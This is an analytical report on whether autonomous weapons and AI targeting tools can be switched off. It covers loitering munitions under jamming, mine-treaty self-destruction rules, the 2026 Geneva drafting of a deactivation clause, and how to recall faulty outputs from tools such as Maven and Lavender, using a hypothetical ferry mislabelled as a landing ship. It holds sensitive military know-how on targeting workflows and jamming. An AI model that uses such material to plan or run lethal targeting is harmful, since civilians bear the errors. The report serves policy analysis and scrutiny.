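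The boundary between following a ship and finding one unaided may be thin, because software that recognises a ship well enough to follow it already has much of what it needs to find one. For a weapon like the Altius, which is semi-autonomous only because of how forces use it, what happens after it loses its link may depend on a setting. A serious commitment to stopping such weapons would therefore need to cover who may change that setting and whether the weapon records the change.

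Ukrainian and Russian forces also keep the link on some drones with a thin glass-fibre cable that radio jammers cannot affect. The operator sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Most of these drones would presumably fall under the directive's exclusion of manually guided munitions, as laser-guided bombs do. The cable can snag or break and limits how far the drone can fly, so it works poorly for a munition that has to circle over a strait for an hour.

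The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require both manual control and the ability to intervene or terminate, which would create a new problem for drones that finish the attack alone. An automatic stop after loss of link could satisfy the requirement for intervention or termination, but an operator cannot manually control a jammed drone. Liang reports that systems would also have to keep records of their target selection data and logic. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes, so it would have to send those records before impact, over the link that the enemy is jamming.

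### What the Red Cross would ask of these weapons

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target human beings. For all others, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which forces use them. It also proposed requirements for human-machine interaction to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

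A loitering munition that searches for soldiers by itself would be illegal under these rules, with or without a link. One that searches for warships would remain legal under two conditions. First, its targets should be objects that are military by nature, such as landing ships, although the effect of this limit depends on how well the munition recognises them. Second, forces should use it only where there are no civilians. The second condition may matter more to the coastal unit than the link does, because a strait with a regular ferry service is a poor place to use such a weapon even if nobody jams the link.

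The directive and the Red Cross both call for limits on time and area. The directive's limits are meant to keep the weapon within the commander's intentions, however wide those are. The Red Cross wants limits tight enough for a person to exercise judgment about a specific attack, and an hour's search over a whole strait would be hard to reconcile with that.

If an operator must be able to supervise a loitering munition and intervene in time, the munition must not keep searching after its link fails. The Red Cross did not prescribe a response to jamming, but a munition that stops attacking when it loses contact would seem to meet the purpose, since it uses force only while somebody can step in. A warning must also reach the operator early enough to intervene, which for the coastal unit means before the munition dives.

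Commanders object, as they do to abort links on missiles, that one jammer on a landing ship could turn away every munition in the strait, and jamming has been common in the war in Ukraine. Part of the answer is that the Red Cross proposal applies to weapons that select their own targets, so a drone like the Bumblebee, which follows a target chosen by a person, would largely fall outside it. Forces could therefore give up unsupervised search and keep the kind of autonomy that has been most useful against jamming.

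The objection still holds for munitions that do search, and the two sides disagree about how much failure to accept. According to the Department of Defense's 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control. In the coastal case, the department's approach would let a commander accept some risk to ferries to stop an invasion, while Human Rights Watch's view would require the unit to find another way to stop the ships.

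A link can also endanger the people who use it, because an enemy can locate a munition that transmits video or an operator who transmits commands. But an operator does not need video to stop a munition. The analyst found the ferry error in a timetable, and a munition with only a radio receiver could have carried out the resulting order without transmitting anything. Without video, the operator would have had less supervision over the munition than the Red Cross wants, but the order would still have saved the ferry if it had got through the jamming.

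Another objection is that a force cannot launch hundreds of munitions at once if each one needs a person watching it. The search phase needs fewer people than this suggests, because one operator can send the same order to every munition that carries the faulty library. But if ten munitions dive within the same minute, one operator cannot judge ten videos, and the force would have to space out its attacks or assign more people.

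The rule protects the forces that adopt it as well as civilians, even if, as some officers will also say, Russia or China would not follow it. Senator Gallego also asked what would reduce the risks to American troops and their allies if the new directive shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. Short tests miss, for example, how a weapon behaves after losing its link, because testers see this only when they jam it at awkward moments, such as the start of a dive.

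The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece published as the deadline for the new directive arrived, argues for hard-coding human control instead of refining definitions. Under that rule, a loitering munition could not strike without a signal from an operator, and the coastal unit would lose some munitions to jamming. The unit could limit the losses by having an operator select each ship while the link still works and leaving only the final approach to the munition.

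## Can a weapon meet the promise by switching itself off?

A munition that has lost its data link can still stop if it has a built-in mechanism for doing so. Governments required such mechanisms in some weapons more than a century ago, and much of the Geneva text's vocabulary comes from those older rules.

### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war ended. The convention forbids states from laying drifting mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss their target.

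The 1907 rule's one-hour limit starts when human control ends. Under Directive 3000.09, a munition that loses its link may keep searching until its planned time runs out. The 1907 rule is stricter in that respect, although the coastal unit's loitering munitions can fly for about an hour at most anyway.

In 1980 states wrote a similar rule for remotely delivered mines, which are land mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery. Under Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a force had to record accurately where the mines were or fit each one with a neutralising mechanism, either self-acting or remote-controlled. When states amended the protocol in 1996, they dropped the remote-control option and made self-acting mechanisms compulsory for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. The change made sense for weapons that can remain active after a war ends, because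 a remote control is useful only while the force that laid the mines is nearby and willing to use it.

Amended Protocol II (1996) defines the terms later used in Geneva. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralization mechanism automatically makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece. A self-deactivating munition becomes inoperable when a component it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

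If a self-destruction or self-neutralization device breaks, the mine stays live. Self-deactivation makes a good back-up because the battery goes flat without any device having to work, but it leaves the explosive in the ground. It is also permanent, whereas the coastal staff want to switch the ship labels off and later on again. "Deactivate" in the AI policies covers that, but "self-deactivating" in mine law does not.

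The protocol also sets failure limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. Designers must ensure that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, and with both features no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If a force scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may remain on day 30. If 100 remain and none destroys itself late, the back-up must disable at least 99, so it may fail in no more than 1 per cent of them. If only 20 remain, the back-up may fail in one of them, or 5 per cent.

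During the first 30 days, however, all 1,000 mines may be live, and the mechanisms do not protect a farmer who crosses the field on day 10. After 120 days, up to 99 dead mines may still lie there, and clearance teams have to treat every one as dangerous.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses the same idea to decide which weapons are banned. It prohibits munitions that scatter explosive submunitions, but its definition excludes those with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. After release, such a submunition uses its own sensors to look for a tank, which is close to what diplomats now call an autonomous weapon. The states that joined the ban accepted these submunitions on those conditions and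 did not require a human off-switch.

| Treaty | Weapon | When it must stop | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague VIII, 1907 | Drifting contact mine | Within an hour of leaving human control | Built in |
| Hague VIII, 1907 | Anchored contact mine | On breaking loose | Built in |
| Hague VIII, 1907 | Torpedo | After missing | Built in |
| Protocol II, 1980 | Remotely delivered mine at an unrecorded position | When it no longer serves its military purpose | Built in or remote control |
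| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | Within 30 days, with a back-up by day 120 | Built in |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Submunition that the ban leaves out | No time given | Built in |

The negotiators of these treaties mainly worried about weapons that stay dangerous after their purpose has passed. A loitering munition that dives at a ferry 35 minutes after launch is a different problem, because it goes wrong while it is still meant to be active.

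### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva negotiators in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) brought the mine-law terms into their *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025). The draft lists measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. One is to ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

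The "and/or" wording lets a state choose an off-switch, a built-in mechanism or both. A weapon with a timer therefore complies even if nobody can stop it, and so does one with an off-switch and no timer, even though it would keep going if an enemy jammed the link. In 2019 the Pentagon's advisers similarly settled on "human or automated" disengagement.

The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation. The negotiators set neither a deadline nor a reliability figure for the mechanisms, although Amended Protocol II offered a model for both. On a literal reading, a munition that destroys itself after a month therefore satisfies the second half of the clause.

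Even an electric loitering munition with only its ordinary battery might pass. The mine-law definition of self-deactivating covers any munition that becomes inoperable when its battery runs out, as this one does at the end of every flight. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the battery is the deactivation mechanism. That argument fails if the warhead's fuze has its own power supply or needs none, because the munition would then crash with a live warhead.

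A timer is an odd item on a list of measures for human control. The argument for including it is that a person sets the timer and so exercises judgement in advance. Israel's delegation made this argument more generally in September 2026, telling the group that people may exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising the weapon throughout. The list also contains limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, so a state that followed all of it would not rely on the timer alone. But people set these limits before launch too, as they do the timer.

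### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

The December draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The June 2026 version, quoted in legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), has nearly the same wording. Sari writes that the ability to select a target separates these weapons from decision-support tools and from weapons that only deliver force against a target a person has chosen.

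Decision-support tools fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because they inform a human decision. The coastal unit's software stays outside it as long as an officer approves each ship. If the unit removed the officer and let the software send targets straight to the launcher, the two together might count as one autonomous weapon. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the campaign group Article 36 warned that the phrase "integrated combination" in an earlier draft could imply a single physical unit, although such a weapon's functions may be spread over several places. The word "functionally", added later, makes that narrow reading harder.

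For missiles, the details of the definition matter more. Just before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose or main function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the definition covers the weapon.

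The definition therefore covers the loitering munitions when the crew sends them to hunt any landing ship, but not an ordinary fire-and-forget missile when an officer has chosen the ship. The US Department of Defense draws the same line between choosing a flotilla and choosing a type of ship in Directive 3000.09.

A weapon that can either strike a target people have chosen or select its own is harder to classify. The United States goes by how the crew uses it, as it told the group in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) with the example of a missile that recognises tanks. The Chair's emphasis on capability suggests that such a missile is always covered, but the exclusion for targets that people have chosen depends on use. The Chair asked delegations to read the two sentences together. That still leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer must fit an off-switch to a missile that its crew only ever fires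 at chosen ships.

One delegation objected to a proposal that the exclusion apply only if people determine both the target and the moment of engagement. In its view, a person has already made the critical judgement once the specific target is fixed. The proposal would have made fire-and-forget missiles more likely to fall within the definition, because the crew chooses when to launch but the missile completes the attack by itself.

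### The clause between June and September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the meeting, lists a version of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The December list had five measures for human judgement and control, and the July draft had four, including the one on deactivation. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the Red Cross's comments on the July draft, insisted that governments keep the detail in all four and regretted that they had already removed the limit to targets that are military by nature, such as warships.

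The measure was shorter by the time delegates debated it on 1 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the debate that the UN made with automatic speech recognition and does not treat as an official record. The software renders LAWS as "laws" or "loss" and often drops the letters of sub-paragraphs, so a single quotation is weak evidence of the measure's wording. However, remarks by several speakers suggest the same wording. The United Arab Emirates spoke of weapons that "can be deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner", Ecuador and Sri Lanka used almost the same words, and the United States criticised the phrase "in a timely manner".

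By then, the clause seems to have dropped the explicit option of self-acting mechanisms. That would be a considerable change, because "timely" now applies to everything left. Nobody had stated who does the deactivating, and delegations read the shorter clause differently. The Red Cross's delegate said the measure requires that "a user can do the things listed", which implies a person with a control. Sri Lanka tied timely deactivation to real-time control. China read the clause as a demand that some weapons could not meet, pointing out that some small ones deactivate automatically after losing their connection.

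China proposed an amendment under which developers should incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". This is hard to reconcile with its 2022 position, which lists the impossibility of termination as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon, because under the amendment a state could decide that a particular weapon needs no means of termination.

The United States objected to "timely", arguing that the law of armed conflict does not "abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". The older treaties do set limits of an hour, 30 days and 120 days, and the United States is a party to both the Hague convention and Amended Protocol II. Its delegation could correctly reply that those rules apply to particular weapons and that a general time limit would be new. The remaining question is whether autonomous weapons should have their own rule.

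The American alternative was to neutralise or deactivate a weapon, "to the extent feasible", when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. The delegation took this wording from Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II, which governs remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel ones. The protocol is stricter on anti-personnel mines, for which it sets the figures of 30 and 120 days and makes no allowance for feasibility.

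In the strait, the American trigger would come too late, because a munition hunting landing ships still serves its military purpose when it mistakes a ferry for one. The United States partly filled this gap with a second proposal, for feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor and intervene in the weapon's operation. Together, the two proposals improve on the December clause by dealing separately with clearing up a weapon that has finished its task and interrupting one that is still at work, so a state could not offer a timer as a substitute for intervention. Under the phrase "to the extent feasible", a state could still say that it had no practical way to intervene.

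Delegations also disagreed about whether states had to follow the list. Israel wanted the measures to apply "where appropriate", and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The Red Cross and Egypt treated the measures as a minimum. Pakistan's delegate said the list was not a menu, and asked the group not to make it optional, even if it could not make it mandatory.

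The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but whether the deactivation clause survived has to be inferred from indirect evidence. The Chair presented the revised draft a day earlier and described the main changes to the list of measures without mentioning deactivation. He had split the first measure in two, which moved each later one down by a letter. On 4 September Türkiye still cited the measure on mission parameters, which had come just before deactivation, by its new letter. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost and does not include deactivation.

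The measure therefore probably survived in words close to those of 1 September, but this evidence is indirect because none of these accounts quotes the adopted wording. Only the report itself, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, can settle the question. Even if the clause is there, it is weaker than it looks on its own. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others had the references to predictability and reliability removed. Those references were the nearest thing to a standard for how often a self-acting mechanism may fail. Türkiye also placed on record that the report creates no new legal obligations.

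The same debate changed the phrase at the head of the list. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The compromise in September was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modifies "control". Pakistan's delegate warned that this could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". Under that reading, a weapon whose only stop is a timer could count as controlled.

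### Is an automatic stop as good as a human one?

The main argument for treating an automatic stop as equal to one ordered by an operator is that it works without a communications link. Jamming does not affect a clock, and an enemy cannot send false commands to a weapon that has no receiver. An automatic stop also does not depend on an operator being awake, watching and willing to call off an attack.

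Another argument is speed. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack, whereas an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort at any point. The Red Cross partly agrees, holding that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always to control the weapon directly.

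However, an automatic stop responds only to conditions that somebody foresaw and that the weapon can detect. The coastal unit's munition carries the faulty ship library, so its internal checks provide no basis for sparing the ferry, and its timer runs without any information about the ferry.

Sari considers a more cautious weapon that breaks off an attack whenever it would raise legal questions the weapon cannot resolve, for example when the weapon predicts damage to any civilian object. He regards this as the least technically demanding way to comply with the law after launch, though it would make the weapon noticeably less useful. This design would protect a fishing boat next to a landing ship if the munition recognised the boat, but not the ferry, which the munition misidentifies as the military target.

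People miss errors too, as the coastal crews did, but a person who can stop a weapon can act on information from outside it, such as a timetable or a telephone call from the ferry company. Norway made a similar argument on legal grounds, saying that a decision before activation is not always enough because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people should keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation, a requirement that a munition with only a timer would not meet. Singapore, Finland and Israel objected to the proposal.

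Engineers could fit the munition with a receiver for the identity signals that passenger ships broadcast by radio, and program it not to attack any ship that identifies itself as a ferry. This check would not depend on the faulty library. But the enemy could protect a landing ship by broadcasting a ferry's identity, so a commander might well order the crew to turn the check off.

The table compares the kinds of stop in the strait. The target check is one that uses only the munition's camera and library.

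| Situation | Timer | Target check on board | Operator's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry has the wrong label, link works | Only if time runs out first | No | Yes, if the warning arrives before the dive |
| Ferry has the wrong label, enemy jams the link | Only if time runs out first | No | No |
| Fog makes the picture too poor to match | Only if time runs out first | Yes | Yes, if someone is watching and the link works |
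| Crew abandons its post while a munition is still searching | Yes | No | No |

In the jammed case with the wrong label, only limits that people set before launch can help. If a ferry crosses every half hour, a 60-minute search will meet about two ferries, while a ten-minute search will meet at most one and often none. A shorter timer reduces the danger without the weapon having to detect anything, but it also makes the weapon less likely to find a landing ship.

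Automatic and human stops fail in different circumstances, so a rule that accepts either gives up much of the protection of having both. Requiring both for every weapon would be unreasonable, as Singapore's example shows. A workable rule could always require an automatic stop, and also require a human one wherever the weapon normally operates for longer than its users need to react. The loitering munitions would then need both, while an air-defence interceptor would need only the automatic stop, although its launcher should still have an off-switch.

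### An instrument to be drafted by 2028

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules by September 2026, including 70 voting parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a majority of its members. The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not decide the matter at the review conference in November.

Citing Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations there, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Under the 21 November compromise to "elaborate" an instrument, a group of experts will report back in 2028, and the legal force of the result is undecided.

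This leaves the wording on deactivation open to another round of drafting. The American wording on feasibility, China's "as needed", and Ireland and Norway's calls for a lasting human capacity to act are all likely to come up again. France wants a document with binding and non-binding parts, and the clause could end up in either.

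## What does it mean to deactivate a decision-support tool that fires nothing?

An administrator can close the coastal unit's recommendation software in seconds, without a data link, timer or crash point. Dealing with the labels it has already sent out is harder, because they stay in target lists, approvals and firing orders.

The AI policies cover decision-support software, but the rules on weapons mostly don't, so staff have little guidance beyond the general promise to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems."

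### What Maven and the Israeli tools hand on

The best-documented tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024 and uses more now. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. When a user clicks on a target, the software proposes aircraft or units that could strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. In Iran, those courses of action included the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

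Maven launches nothing, and its list of targets goes to a commander, as the newsletter Tech Brew points out. CSIS describes how a user can also order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects. If the staff switched off the whole platform in an emergency, they could lose the channel for cancelling orders and the pictures that show where their strikes are going. With such a tool, they should call off the strikes before shutting it down, or shut down only the faulty part.

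Israeli tools in Gaza produce other kinds of output. The magazine *+972*, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, described several in 2023 and 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and a third tool alerts officers when a marked person goes home. Officers also described software that estimated how many civilians were in a house. If half of a neighbourhood had left, it counted a house with ten usual residents as holding five. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

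Some of these outputs last much longer than others. An alert that someone has come home is useless a few hours later, but a name can stay on a list for months. The officers told *+972* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Switching it off would not have removed any of those names from the list.

In the strait, the wrong label, "landing ship", spoils everything the software calculates from it. The software nominates the ferry as a target, gives it a high priority because landing ships carry troops, and estimates that a strike would kill no civilians. It then suggests a missile and a firing position. By the time the order reaches a crew, it may contain only coordinates and a weapon, and the crew could not tell from it that software was involved or that the software was faulty.

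### Five acts that "deactivate" could mean

A commander who orders the staff to deactivate the software could mean any of five actions, and each one depends on preparations that the staff have to make before something goes wrong.

| Act | What it changes | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop producing outputs | No new labels, nominations or estimates | A control for the faulty function, and someone with the authority to use it |
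| Stop using the outputs | Staff disregard what the software still produces | An order that reaches every user, and another source for the same information |
| Recall outputs already passed on | Nominations and orders that rest on the error come off the lists | A record of each output, its recipients and the decisions that used it |
| Return to an earlier version | An older model produces the new outputs | A stored copy with its settings, and tests showing that it lacks the error |
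| Go back to manual work | People identify the ships | Trained staff, access to the raw data, and recent practice |

Stopping the outputs sounds simplest, but it requires someone with the authority to do it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, interprets the 2020 principle as giving the system's operator the ability to disengage or deactivate it. A missile battery has an operator, but Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a conference of defence officials. CSIS writes that analysts review and validate the labels, so a user can presumably reject one yellow box. Switching off the model that drew it would affect every other user, and the principle doesn't indicate who may decide to do that.

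The staff may prefer to stop using the software but leave it running. Engineers could then compare its labels with the ferry timetable and see whether a correction works. But an officer who still sees "landing ship" next to a dot on the map has to make an effort to disregard it, so the software should hide the labels from everyone except the engineers.

Forces seem least prepared for recall. Paragraph F of the Political Declaration calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation that defence personnel can audit, and the commentary by Steene and Jenks ties this to how a tool was developed. An auditor could therefore learn which images the ship-labelling model was trained on, but not which strikes followed from its nominations. Tracing those strikes would require each nomination to have a number, a date, the version of the model that produced it and a list of the people and programs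 that received it.

An attack in Syria in 2019 shows why such records matter years later. During the American raid on the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software's part in the attack became public only this year, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of its second review. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. If engineers later found a fault in the model that recognised vehicles, the Pentagon would need to know which attacks to re-examine. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has that information.

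Forces also share these tools' outputs with partners. CSIS describes a Maven function that helps staff release intelligence products to partner networks, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that NATO acquired its own version of the system in 2025. If a country recalled a wrong label only from its own forces, an ally that had received it would still have it.

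Returning to an earlier version helps if the error came with an update. If the developer never trained the model on this class of ferry, last year's version has the same gap, and going back to it would also undo any repairs engineers have made since. Errors can also come from other parts of the software. Defense One (2026) notes, for example, that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is only one component of Maven. The staff have to know which component produced the error before they replace one.

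Returning to manual work takes more people. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps using Maven, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that has cut those posts cannot refill them quickly. It may also lack the old equipment, since the Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This suggests that staff in the strait could do without the labels but keep the merged map of radar and camera data.

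Suppose 60 ships pass through the strait each day and an analyst needs ten minutes to identify each one. That is ten hours of work a day, which two analysts can manage. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. If each had needed 40 minutes of manual work, the total would have been about 670 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 84 people. A small unit could return to manual work at the end of a tiring week, but a campaign on that scale would have to strike fewer targets, and a commander who promises a manual fallback should be ready to accept that.

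The Pentagon has also lost some of the people best able to check targets by hand. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme, which began in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

### The 80 nominations in the strait

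Suppose the coastal unit's software nominated 80 targets in the past week. When the analyst finds the ferry error, 50 are waiting for review. The officer has approved another 18 that have not yet been hit, including the target of the missile in flight, and crews have hit the other 12. Switching off the software stops new nominations but changes none of these 80.

The staff first have to find the nominations that rest on the error. A search for the label "landing ship" finds 20. But the software has also nominated five small vessels as escorts because they sail close to a vessel it has labeled a landing ship. If that vessel is a ferry, the supposed escorts may be tugs and pilot boats. A search by label misses them, so the staff can find them only if the software recorded why it nominated each vessel.

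| Nominations | Total | Labelled "landing ship" | "Escort" of a landing ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| Approved, not yet struck | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Struck | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 5 |

The 18 approved targets come first. An officer has approved each one, so the crews would carry out the strikes even if someone had deleted the software. The staff have to withdraw the orders and get confirmation from each crew, starting with the missile in flight if it can receive a command. The legal duty to cancel an attack applies once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, but the staff know only that five of the 18 may be. The cautious course is to hold all 18 and release the other 13 after a check, though a commander who expects an invasion that night may refuse to hold so many. With good records, the staff could hold only the five.

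The 50 waiting nominations are easy to forget because they have harmed nobody. If they stay in the queue, the officer on the next shift may approve one without having heard about the ferries. The staff should pull out the 16 suspect ones and check each ship against the timetable, its radio identification or a camera image. At ten minutes each, this takes two hours and 40 minutes. Deleting the whole queue would be quicker, but some of the 13 are probably real landing ships, and the staff would lose the evidence of what the software did.

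No kind of deactivation can help with the 12 targets already struck. The staff have to find out quickly what the weapons hit, because people may be in the water. The Second Geneva Convention obliges the parties to search for the shipwrecked after each engagement. The staff also have to correct their records. If three of the "landing ships" were ferries, the commander is planning around enemy losses that never happened. And if the developer uses confirmed strikes as training examples, the next version of the model will be trained on three ferries that the unit confirmed as warships.

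Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, treats this last group as the most important. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he argues that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. He argues that a force that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

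The strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, shows how a bad entry can stay on a target list. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so every account of the cause comes from unnamed officials and outside experts. In March, former officers told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command has maintained for decades. Staff would have removed it had they known about the school. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one before this strike.

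According to a later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, which relies on CNN's sources, images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Three years later, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the target database.

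If these accounts are right, of the first four acts in the table, only a recall that reached the database would have saved the school by itself. Stopping Maven would have left the entry in place, where another tool or an analyst with a printed list could still have used it. One remedy would be to give every entry an expiry date, after which somebody has to confirm the target again. But O'Connor's summary of the press reports includes ignored warnings, and staff might also ignore an expiry date if they can click past it.

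### Can staff simply ignore the advice?

Some people would say that a tool that only advises needs no off-switch, because an officer can refuse any recommendation. For the supply forecaster, being able to refuse is enough.

The argument depends on officers refusing when they should, and research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they will. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports the largest experiment on the question in a security setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with or without suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little more over-trusted it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the size of the effect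 may be quite different in a headquarters. But the over-trust appeared among people with a little knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a short training course.

In a smaller trial from 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with a chatbot's suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half of them, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, but they scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received correct suggestions. The trial was small and medicine is not targeting, but the doctors were working in their own field, had time to think and faced no enemy.

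Officers in a war have less time. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon's AI chief counted 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These rates indicate how much reviewing the staff had to get through, but not how long they spent on each target, since many teams worked at the same time and planners had prepared part of the list in advance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. In Gaza, officers told *+972* that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and some 3,700 would be errors.

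The coastal unit's figures contain a similar warning sign. The officer has reviewed 30 nominations and approved all of them. This alone doesn't prove that the officer has stopped checking, because a good tool would also have a high approval rate. But a commander who saw it could have added a few known ferries to the nominations to test whether the officer was still checking.

Ignoring the software's advice also doesn't help when the software misses a target. If it labels a real landing ship as a ferry, it makes no nomination for the officer to refuse. Only the manual method, in which somebody looks at every ship, would catch that error. And when one officer disregards a bad label without telling anyone, officers at the other units still receive it.

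Switching off a decision-support tool can also do harm, and Albergotti's sources give the best argument against doing it lightly. They blame people for the strike in Minab and think AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. New walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, and an internet search turned up the school. Software that compares images might have saved it, and a commander who turned off "the AI" after a scandal could be turning off that function too. However, in Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since. The figures are still a good argument for switching off functions under specific conditions, such as image labels in fog,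 instead of waiting for a disaster and then arguing about the whole tool.

### Proposals for such tools, and the missing record of pauses

When it discusses decision-support tools, the Red Cross focuses on the people who use them. It wants the tools to support human judgement without replacing it, and its advisers have suggested that a force could use the time the tools save to think longer about each decision instead of making more decisions. That would partly address the problem of pace, but it conflicts with the reason armies buy the software. According to Feldstein, they currently use it to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

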